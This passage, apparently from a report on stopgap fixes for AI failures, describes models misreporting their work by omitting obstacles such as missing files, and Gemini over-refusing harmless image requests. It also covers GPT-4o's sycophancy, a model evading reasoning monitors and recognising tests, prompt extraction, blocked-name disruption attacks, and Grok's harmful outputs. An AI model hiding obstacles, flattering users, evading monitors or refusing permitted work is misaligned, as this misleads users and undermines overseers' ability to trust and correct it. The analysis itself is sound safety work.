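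Withdrawing the feature was elimination, the strongest control in the hierarchy, for the users it covered. Character.AI still had to identify those users, since a 15-year-old who passes for an adult keeps the feature. It therefore introduced new age checks at the same time, so the elimination depended on an account rule.

Character.AI's time limit does better on the four questions than Bing's limit did. It had an end date less than four weeks away, and the company had already chosen what would follow. The company also lost some of its young users' time while the limit was in place, although it would lose more with the closure. Character.AI did not publicly name one person as responsible, but this mattered less with the end date so close. Unlike Microsoft, which had loosened its limit until it hardly affected anyone, Character.AI reduced the time allowed to zero.

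### Break reminders required by law

A break reminder is less demanding for a company than a time limit, but the user can dismiss it. It is an administrative control with the same "decision-to-use" weakness as the older needle devices, because it works only if the user chooses to act. Legislators have nevertheless begun to require break reminders.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs. An operator that knows a user is a minor must by default show a clear notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. The notice must remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

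In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment. The draft used a shorter interval and would require providers to prompt all users, not only minors, to pause after two hours of continuous use.

Neither interval matches what experiments show about models. At one turn a minute, three hours is 180 turns, more than three times as long as the longest conversations that Salmani and Lewis tested. The reminders are better understood as an attempt to limit the user's time than as protection against a model whose safeguards weaken. SB 243 separately requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicidal content.

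Evidence from TikTok suggests that reminders do little to reduce the time people spend on an app. In October 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. TikTok had tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for an hour. Their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, a drop of 1.4%. This result does not support relying on reminders to shorten long chatbot conversations. However, companion chatbots differ from video feeds, and a reminder that the chatbot is not human might affect some users in ways that minutes of use do not measure.

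Applying the four questions to California's SB 243 shows how a reminder can become permanent. The law sets no end date for the requirement. Each operator must show the reminder, but nobody is responsible for replacing it, and the law does not require work on anything better. Showing the reminder costs almost nothing. An operator that develops a more effective safeguard must still show it unless the legislature changes the law.

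That permanence is useful because an operator cannot quietly drop the reminder when it becomes inconvenient. The permanence would do more good if operators also had to find out whether the reminder works. From July 2027, SB 243 requires them to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users took a break.

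## System prompt fixes in deployed products

Companies can change a system prompt quickly, so a new instruction is often the first fix they try. Four cases at OpenAI and xAI can be followed from the first edit to whatever replaced it.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, cites a Reddit user's example in which the model described a joke business plan as genius and encouraged its inventor to invest $30,000 in it.

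OpenAI knew by Sunday 27 April that it had a problem, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The prompt change reduced the harm in the meantime, and Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called it a temporary fix.

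OpenAI did not publish the two prompts, but Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing them. Willison compared the copies. The earlier prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The later one replaced that instruction with a request to be warm and honest and a ban on sycophantic flattery.

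If the copies are accurate, the edit both banned flattery and deleted a harmful instruction. The ban works only if the model follows it, while the deletion removes one cause of the fault without relying on the model to follow a new instruction. When a company reports only that it "updated the system prompt", outsiders can't tell which kind of fix it made.

OpenAI's explanation also changed within days. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, first wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and that it had "found an antidote". By 2 May, OpenAI was attributing the flattery mainly to training. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward,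 which had been limiting flattery. If that explanation is right, editing the prompt could not have fixed the problem completely.

Some expert testers had also told OpenAI before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, a small trial showed that users liked the new version, and no pre-launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model and later called this "the wrong call". It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking future launches over behaviour, even when the only evidence against a model is testers' judgement.

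In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first statement, OpenAI promised to refine both training and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. So OpenAI expected to still need prompt instructions after the rollback. Its GPT-5 system card, published that August, confirms that it had also adjusted the system prompt for the older version of GPT-4o that stayed in use. The card says system prompts are easy to modify but less powerful than further training.

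For GPT-5, OpenAI scored conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a test designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. OpenAI designed both the reward and the test, so the result could partly reflect training on cases like those in the test, the problem Kutasov and colleagues found with honeypots. Early measurements on real conversations are more reassuring, with sycophancy falling by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

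This more thorough fix arrived a little over three months after the prompt change, but it did not end the use of GPT-4o. When GPT-5 replaced the older model in ChatGPT, so many people objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. The company had a better substitute but left the original available, much as the Texas hospital kept its old syringes after introducing safer ones. The hospital's staff, however, had not campaigned for the old version as many GPT-4o users had.

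### Where the goblins came from

In its first statement about GPT-4o, OpenAI also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. One that it later offered, Nerdy, gave its models a habit of mentioning goblins. The fault was harmless, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it in unusual detail, from the first complaints to the cause in training.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to count those mentions too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI looked again.

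ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality had its own system prompt, which demanded "playful use of language", but the prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI also compared responses to the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for a nerdy style tended to be higher for responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

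The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also spread to conversations without it. OpenAI tracked conversations with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It suspects a feedback loop in which the reward for playful answers, some of which contain goblins, leads the model to mention goblins more often, and developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which makes goblins still more common. The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics.

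OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's output fell. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, goblins still appeared in its output more often than in GPT-5.4's. Withdrawing a feature counts as elimination, but here it removed only the setting in which the habit was most common, and the habit was also in GPT-5.5's weights.

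Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, immediately noticed its mentions of goblins. The company added an instruction against them to the developer prompt, Codex's equivalent of a system prompt. Unlike most stopgaps, this one was added after OpenAI had corrected the underlying reward and data, so it was needed only until the company could train another model.

OpenAI also published a command for users who liked the goblins. It copies the instructions stored on the user's computer, deletes every line containing the word "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. OpenAI could offer this as a joke because the goblin metaphors were harmless. For a dangerous fault, an instruction that anyone can delete would be useless, and the attack tests showed that even an instruction users can't delete does little against a determined user.

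It is unclear whether later models still needed the instruction. OpenAI's account, dated 29 April 2026, ends with GPT-5.5. According to 9to5Mac, the GPT-5.6 models followed in July, so OpenAI had time to train them with the corrected reward and filtered data. If OpenAI's diagnosis was right, these models should have needed the instruction less. They could still have learned the habit from examples that the filter missed, particularly if earlier models had written them.

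Finding the line in GPT-5.6's instructions would not settle the question either, because an engineer may carry an old instruction forward without checking whether it still does anything. Someone would have to give the model the same tasks with and without the line and count how often it mentions goblins. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's command made half of this test possible by letting anyone run the model without the instruction.

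### Grok's prompt edits

Changes to Grok's system prompt caused the harm that xAI then had to fix. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review.

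In February, users had found an earlier edit of this kind, which instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had added it without asking, and the company removed it.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, require review before any employee could change a prompt, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. All three measures depend on people to read the published prompts, review each change carefully, and notice bad answers and act on them.

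In July the prompt failed again, this time through xAI's own update. The line about "politically incorrect" claims was visible in the public repository, and xAI deleted it on 8 July, the day of the antisemitic posts. Its later apology focused on other lines, in the outdated code. xAI had removed instructions one at a time to find which caused the behaviour. The lines it blamed included one telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct and another telling it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering.

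That second line closely resembles GPT-4o's instruction to match the user's vibe. Imitation can make a chatbot pleasant to talk to in a friendly conversation, but on a public network it gives hostile users influence over what the chatbot publishes. The similarity suggests that when companies instruct a chatbot to adapt to the user, they should test the instruction with angry or malicious users as well as pleasant ones.

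The review requirement introduced in May addressed the risk of an employee acting alone. It could do little about a change the company itself intended to make, unless reviewers also tested the change's effects. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from GPT-4o, writing that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. A new sentence in a prompt can alter every conversation at once, so it deserves the same tests as a new model, even if testing takes away some of the speed that makes prompt changes attractive.

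Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, also soon needed prompt fixes. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found jokes about the previous day's posts, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. On 15 July, xAI announced new instructions telling the model to form its views independently and not to trust outside sources about its identity. The MechaHitler incident had left material online that helped cause the surname problem, and restoring the old prompt could not remove that material.

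Musk acknowledged the limits of this approach that month, writing that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the large model underneath the product. He expected the next foundation model to be better because xAI was choosing its training data more selectively. Selecting training data would rank much higher as a fix than adding another instruction, though filtering may do little against toxicity.

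An operator can repair a system prompt in minutes, but the Grok cases show that one employee can break it just as fast. Retraining is slower partly because several people have to prepare the data, run the training and test the result, which gives them more chances to catch a mistake, though they can still miss it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An operator can also easily restore the exact text of an old prompt, an advantage that retraining lacks.

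### Codex and the missing obstacles

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

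An omission of this kind can do damage. Suppose an agent has to update a company's price list from three spreadsheets and cannot open one of them. If it reports the problem, the user can find the spreadsheet, but if it updates the list from the other two and reports that it has finished, a third of the prices may be out of date and the user has no reason to check.

OpenAI knew about this fault at launch, which is a clear improvement on the GPT-4o case in April 2025, when the company had no launch test for sycophancy and had to learn about it from users. Its system card of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), already included a test named "Blocker Deception", and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section with the same name.

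The company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found that the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. It evidently judged the omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra less serious, or thought the instructions reduced them enough to allow a release. Either judgement may be reasonable, but it makes an administrative control part of the case for releasing the model.

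An instruction is fairly well suited to this problem. The user of a coding agent normally wants an honest report, so nobody in the conversation is trying to defeat the fix. The task also gives the model no obvious reason to conceal a missing file, although training may have rewarded reports that sound successful. Reliability in ordinary use matters most, and a substantial reduction in omissions is worthwhile even if a few remain.

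It would be harder to rely on the model's written reasoning to check that it follows the instruction. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the system card's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may report obstacles more faithfully during the test than in real work. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI should expect monitoring of written reasoning to have little value soon where it matters most.

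A more direct check would use error records from the agent's tools. The software that runs the agent's commands records when a command fails or a file is missing, and Codex could attach a list of these errors to the final report. That would be an engineering control, because it wouldn't depend on the model to disclose the errors. The list would miss obstacles that never produce an error message. It would also include many trivial failures, so users might stop reading it, as they did with repeated approval requests.

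Instructions in Codex don't automatically protect people who use the model elsewhere. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same time in Codex, in ChatGPT Work and through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their products. Those companies write their own system prompts, so any that switched to the new model without adding a similar instruction would get the fault. Retraining would have improved the model for everyone who used it.

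Some early users complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the models ended too soon, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Stopping early is a different fault from hiding an obstacle, but the two together would be especially harmful because the user would receive unfinished work with no sign that it was unfinished.

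By early December the Codex instructions had been in use for less than three weeks, too short to tell whether they are a stopgap. The goblin case suggests that to replace them, OpenAI would have to find out which part of training favours incomplete reports, correct it, and train another model with the correction in place from the start.

### Old instructions and new models

An instruction that corrected one model can be useless or harmful with the next. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that OpenAI suggests developers revisit instructions to "be concise", because the new model already writes more concisely by default. An operator who added that line to make a wordy model briefer might now get answers that are too short. An agent's final report could, for example, fail to mention that a file was missing. Nobody has shown that this happens,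 but a developer could easily test it.

Old lines also take up space in the model's input. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* recommends that developers revisit their task prompts and instruction files to avoid unnecessary text. Too many lines can weaken one another, as with Barnett's warning labels. A long prompt also makes it harder for staff to notice conflicting lines.

### What prompt archives record

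Published prompts let readers follow individual corrections over time. Anthropic has included the prompts for its Claude apps in its release notes since August 2024. xAI has published Grok's since May 2025. OpenAI publishes the instructions for its models in Codex with the program's public code.

Anthropic's record is the most useful for this purpose because it is arranged by model and date. The table tracks four instructions that each appear to correct a weakness in a model.

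| Instruction | In the prompt for | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Do not begin a reply with "Certainly" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, July 2024 | Absent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 |
| Count letters one by one before giving a total | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Absent for Claude 4, May 2025 |
| Do not open by praising the user's question | Claude 4, May 2025 | Still there for Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 |
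| Donald Trump won the 2024 US election | Claude 4, May 2025 | Still there for Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 |

Anthropic removed the first two lines within months, each when it released a new model. The software writer Drew Breunig compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 and concluded that Anthropic had probably fixed the older weaknesses in training. If so, these lines worked as stopgaps. The line about praise outlasted at least one change of model. Anthropic added it less than a month after OpenAI's rollback, so it may have been as much a precaution prompted by OpenAI's trouble as a response to Claude's own behaviour.

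The election line differs because it supplies a fact instead of correcting a behavior. Most of a model's training text was written before any recent event, so the model may answer unreliably about the event even if some newer text mentions it. An instruction is a sensible long-term fix because it takes little effort to add, nobody gains much by defeating it, and an operator can easily check whether the model gives the right answer.

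xAI's repository shows much shorter lives. The "politically incorrect" line appeared there on about 6 July 2025 and was gone two days later. The repository let journalists find the line quickly, which was a real benefit of publication. It also drew attention to the wrong place, if xAI's later account is right that instructions in other code caused most of the harm.

The main weakness of such archives as evidence is that they contain only the text a company chose to publish, and a product may add more. Claude's prompts, for example, have mentioned reminders that Anthropic's software can insert into a conversation. If a line disappears from the published prompt, the company may have moved it into one of these reminders or replaced it with a filter. Someone reading the archive could mistake either change for a fix to the model.

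Dates in an archive can also mislead. In *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, sayan-oai proposed updating the stable release of Codex because it still had older instructions for GPT-5.6 than the main public version of the code. Dating the new instructions by their first appearance would therefore give the wrong date for many users.

An archive also can't show how well a line worked. A company may delete an instruction because the next model no longer needs it, because it never helped, or because it caused some other fault. It may keep one because tests show that it still matters or because nobody has reviewed it. Only comparing the model's behavior with and without the line can distinguish these explanations. xAI made such comparisons after the July posts, but it did so under pressure and after the harm had occurred. If a company made them routinely and published the results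 with its prompts, readers would have evidence about which instructions work.

### The four questions applied to prompts

The chemical and nuclear cases raise four questions about a fix, which are whether it has an expiry date, whether someone is responsible for removing it, whether anyone is working on a replacement, and whether keeping it has a continuing cost. In their public accounts, OpenAI and xAI give no expiry date for any of these corrective instructions and name nobody responsible for removing them, though they may have assigned the work privately. The system prompt cases differ on the other two questions.

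| Corrective instruction | Work on a replacement | Cost while it stays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: avoid flattery | Rollback began the next day, and GPT-5's training followed | Public criticism until the rollback, then very little |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex: avoid goblins | OpenAI had already corrected the reward and the data | Almost none |
| Grok 4: form views independently | Musk expected better training data to help the next model | Almost none for xAI |
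| GPT-6.2 in Codex: report obstacles | Too early to judge | Some for users who still get incomplete reports |

The two OpenAI cases with the clearest records went well mainly because work on the replacement started early. GPT-4o had embarrassed OpenAI, which could return to an existing model within a day. OpenAI had no earlier version of GPT-5.5 to return to, but it had found the cause of the goblins and could correct it for the next training run. The prompt fixes had no expiry date, but this did little harm in either case.

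The four questions don't fully cover the faults in Grok's prompts. When xAI deleted the harmful lines in May and July, restoring the old prompt was the permanent fix, so nothing needed replacing later. The remaining danger was that someone would add another harmful line, so who may change the prompt and what tests a change must pass matter more for this kind of fault. The four questions do apply to the corrective lines xAI added on 15 July, which could easily stay in place after the model they were written for was no longer in use.

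A new model release is a convenient time for corrective lines in a system prompt to expire. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it 75 days later. If an operator removed every corrective line when it adopted a new model, and restored only those the model failed without, most lines would be tested within a few months. The operator has to run these tests before the new model reaches users, because removing a line that is still needed would bring the fault back for everyone at once.

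The rule would need a calendar date as a backup, since a release can slip or disappear, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. A fixed date would also suit operators that keep one model for years. They are the most likely to forget why a line is there and to lack the original examples of the fault, which they would need to check whether the fault is gone. An operator should therefore save those examples on the day it adds the line.

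## Incident records, blocked outputs and withdrawn features

OpenAI and xAI published enough about their system prompts for outsiders to follow individual fixes. Most companies publish much less, so the broadest evidence on how they respond to AI failures comes from news reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each with one news article.

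The language model GPT-5-mini listed the responses that each article reported and gave each list up to five of 32 labels, most of them from the catalogue in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. This produced 6,893 classified entries. Nearly all the unclassified entries either reported no response or did not describe an actual incident.

The table shows how often some types of response appeared. The ranges cover the three databases, and one entry can count in several rows.

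| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Feature restrictions or usage limits | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3.3–4.4% |

Between a fifth and a quarter of the entries therefore mention some restriction on the product or its use. Filters and changes to a model's alignment belong to the catalogue's technical group. The published totals imply that this group and the governance group together received about 15% of all labels in each database. An average entry has three or four labels, so a share of labels cannot be compared directly with a share of entries, and the figures don't show that companies restrict features more often than they repair models.

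News coverage would distort that comparison anyway. A journalist can easily see that a feature has disappeared or that someone has filed a lawsuit, but a company may retrain a model without telling anyone. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore expect internal repairs to be under-represented. They expect the same of denial, because a company that stays silent rarely makes the news.

### How far to trust the labels

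Two people independently classified 300 of the entries to check the labels. The table shows how often they agreed on the four labels closest to the fixes compared here.

| Label | What it covers | Both people used it | Only one used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature restrictions | Limiting, disabling or removing a capability | 36 | 23 |
| Usage limits | Restricting or pausing use in particular places or contexts | 31 | 25 |
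| Content controls | Detecting, filtering or labelling AI-generated content | 49 | 30 |
| Model alignment | Technical methods to make a model follow human values and intentions | 12 | 7 |

These counts show that the categories are blurred, since the two people disagreed about usage limits almost as often as they agreed. The counts don't measure how common each response is, because the researchers chose the sample so that rare labels would appear often enough to check.

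GPT-5-mini's labels overlapped more with each person's (76% and 81%) than the two people's did with each other (66%). But the model and both people worked from the labels' names without their definitions. The two people also saw only the responses the model had listed, so their agreement doesn't show whether the model missed any.

Some of the errors involve the restriction label itself. One entry, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer, received the label because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news summary tool. The owner of the news site CNET paused the site's AI-written articles, but neither of the two entries on that case received the label.

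The study also counts announced plans, apologies and investigations as responses, without checking whether anyone carried out the plans. This may help explain why its results are more encouraging than those of *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found only a few corrective measures.

Popchanovska and colleagues establish that restriction is a common public response to AI failures, but they stress that their data cannot show whether a response reduced harm or prevented a recurrence. Evidence of whether a restriction works and how long it lasts has to come from individual cases.

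### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In June 2015, soon after Google launched its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised, promised to fix the problem and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

The block was still in place eight years later. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) describes a test with 44 images in which Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. Apple's photo app had almost the same gap. A Google spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of these labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

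Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training images had included too few photos of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before launch. Google says it has since diversified its image data. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could now tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations. Google Lens, which searches the web with a photo, offers some support for this. When reporters gave it a photo of a gorilla, it did not name the animal but found photos of other gorillas.

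The block may therefore have outlasted the fault, but users cannot check, because the block hides the app's mistakes along with its correct answers.

Google might not restore the label even if it had a much better model. If the app labelled a billion pictures of people a day and mistook a person for an ape once in every 100 million, it would still make ten such mistakes a day, and each could cause the same offence as the original one. Few people would gain much from the label. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while" for these reasons.

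The block is a strong barrier because it works without anyone having to remember it, and users cannot get the app to show a label it no longer has.

The block is weak because it covers only certain words in one product. Kayser-Bril reports in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that a Berlin lawyer found pictures of Black people under the label "Animal" on his iPhone. A white colleague found her children under the same label on hers, so these reports don't measure racial bias, but they show how an insulting error can survive under a broader word. Google's Nest security camera also mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person familiar with the incident. The company fixed that fault before release, which did more good than a block added after a public scandal.

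Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* describes the block as a temporary fix that was still in place "nearly a decade later". It reports no new test, so the 2023 results remain the better evidence.

### Names that ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. They soon found other names that had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor.

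ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose the scandal, and it had invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley. Hood threatened to sue in 2023. The technology site Ars Technica first encountered the block on his name in the middle of that year, about 18 months before the public noticed the blocks on other names.

OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake. Within days ChatGPT could write the name again, while other names stayed blocked.

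Replies stopped partway through, so the cause was probably a separate program that checked the output against a list of names. Such a list is much simpler than the trained filters that Anthropic uses for weapons questions. It does not judge whether a statement is harmful, so it blocks true and false statements alike. It therefore works reliably for Hood as long as his name is spelled the usual way, but it also affects everyone else called Brian Hood. Similarly, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

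The block also gave outsiders a way to make ChatGPT fail. Riley Goodside, who is known for finding weaknesses in language models, showed that a blocked name in faint text inside an image could end a conversation. A website owner could also put a blocked name on a page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it. Both methods rely on the filter working, whereas most attacks on a filter try to get something past it.

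The underlying fault is that language models sometimes invent facts, and a list of names protects only people whose complaints have reached the company. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that the Norwegian man killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, a later change made ChatGPT search current news articles when looking for information. This broader approach could also protect people who have never complained, but only if the model searches when it needs to and the articles are accurate.

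### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini. Users soon found that it produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era, and that it refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

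Prabhakar Raghavan, then Google's head of search and related products, explained the cause the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts. He said Google would test the feature extensively before turning it back on.

Google withdrew only the part of the feature that had failed, which was images of people. Gemini could still draw landscapes and animals, but users could no longer generate many harmless pictures, such as a family having breakfast or a nurse at work. A narrower block on historical subjects would have kept these available, but Google had just failed to predict which requests might go wrong, and a narrower block would have required it to do so again.

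Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said a few days later that he hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but it took six months. On 28 August 2024, Google announced that a new image model, Imagen 3, would again generate images of people, starting with paying subscribers who used Gemini in English. Google still ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, images of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

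Google had ended the withdrawal by introducing a substitute model with narrower restrictions. Bringing the feature back in stages also let Google watch for new faults among a smaller group of users before releasing it to everyone. A year later, Google was promoting an image editor in Gemini to both free and paying users, and one of its main attractions was that it kept people recognisable between edits.

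The six-month delay shows how unreliable an early estimate can be, even from someone in charge of the work. The delay did little harm because the feature was off in the meantime. If Google had left the feature running with a line in the system prompt as a stopgap, users would have depended on that line for six months instead of a few weeks.

### Grok's image editing

xAI took nearly the opposite route with Grok. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted the results publicly, often as a reply to the person in the photograph.

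On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then misuse the feature there, and payment records may make users easier to identify. But the restriction didn't change what the feature could do, and free users could still reach similar tools through Grok's separate app and website. The British government objected that X had turned creating unlawful images into a premium service.

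Five days later, X announced a technical block that would stop Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block the generation of such images where they are illegal.

Five days is a short time for an engineering change, but Grok could produce many sexualised images in that time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million of them in 11 days around the new year. At that rate, each day's delay would mean more than 250,000 further images, though the limit to subscribers presumably reduced the number. X could have switched off editing of photographs of people while it built the block, as Google had done with Gemini.

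Reuters tested the new restrictions. Nine of its reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked the Grok chatbot for sexualised versions, often warning it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The drop could be due to chance.

These results don't directly contradict X's announcement, which mainly concerned Grok's public account. Reuters found that this account was no longer producing images in the same volume. The block had covered the most visible route but left another open. Similarly, an operator may stop an email assistant from sending messages but forget that it can share documents.

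Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly the same requests, so the methods available at the time could block at least simple requests of this kind. The reporters did not use elaborate jailbreaks. That makes Grok's results worse, but it also means the test is weak evidence of how its rivals would handle a determined attacker.

The person at risk in this case was usually someone other than the user. A woman whose photograph was on X could not protect herself by using Grok carefully, and a warning to users would have relied on the people who were misusing it. Under the hierarchy of controls, this is a strong reason to remove the function first and then work out which parts are safe to restore.

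### Why some blocks stay

The four questions about stopgaps help explain why Google restored Gemini's images of people within months but left the gorilla label out for years. The table includes only information the companies have made public.

| Fix | End date | Named owner | Work on a replacement | Cost while it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos: no labels for apes or monkeys | None | None | Better image data, but no announced plan to restore the labels | Slight for most users and almost none for Google |
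| ChatGPT: blocked names | None | None | Search may reduce false claims | Falls mostly on people who share a blocked name |
| Gemini: no images of people | Only a hope of restoring them within weeks | None, though senior executives discussed the return publicly | A new image model | Google lacked a feature that rivals offered |
| Grok: editing for subscribers only | None | None | A technical block followed in five days | Continued abuse, and pressure from governments |

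None of the four fixes had a firm end date, so end dates cannot explain the difference. The harm each fix did to the company's business fits better. Google had a commercial reason to restore Gemini's images of people, while the ability to find gorillas affects almost nobody's choice of photo app. Four cases cannot prove that business harm was decisive, but Microsoft's session limit for Bing fits the same pattern. Microsoft loosened the limit quickly while it annoyed users and slowly once it no longer did.

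A company may have good reason to keep a block in place for years. Google gave a considered reason for keeping its block, and it is fairly convincing because the block barely inconveniences users. Blocking names permanently is harder to defend, because it affects people who have nothing to do with the original complaint. But the block on Hood's name has to stay until a better fix is ready, because if OpenAI lifted it while the model still invented facts, the model might defame him again.

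Blocks can also stay in place because nobody is responsible for removing them. OpenAI lifted its mistaken block on the name David Mayer within days of the block being widely joked about. This suggests that nobody had been reviewing the list closely, though OpenAI has not said how long the name had been on it.

Published safety documents give little information about who is responsible for such lists. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines what leading developers have disclosed about controlling the coding agents they use internally. The developers' documents describe safeguards such as lists of permitted commands, but they don't identify who writes the policies behind them or who has the authority to pause or restrict an agent. Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have assigned these jobs without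 saying so. The paper covers internal agents, so it offers only an analogy for blocked names, but a list that nobody owns would be as likely to go out of date in either setting.

Withdrawing a feature protects people more reliably than any of the other fixes, but the withdrawal may not last. CNET, which eventually corrected more than half of its AI-written articles, told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles. By February, it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

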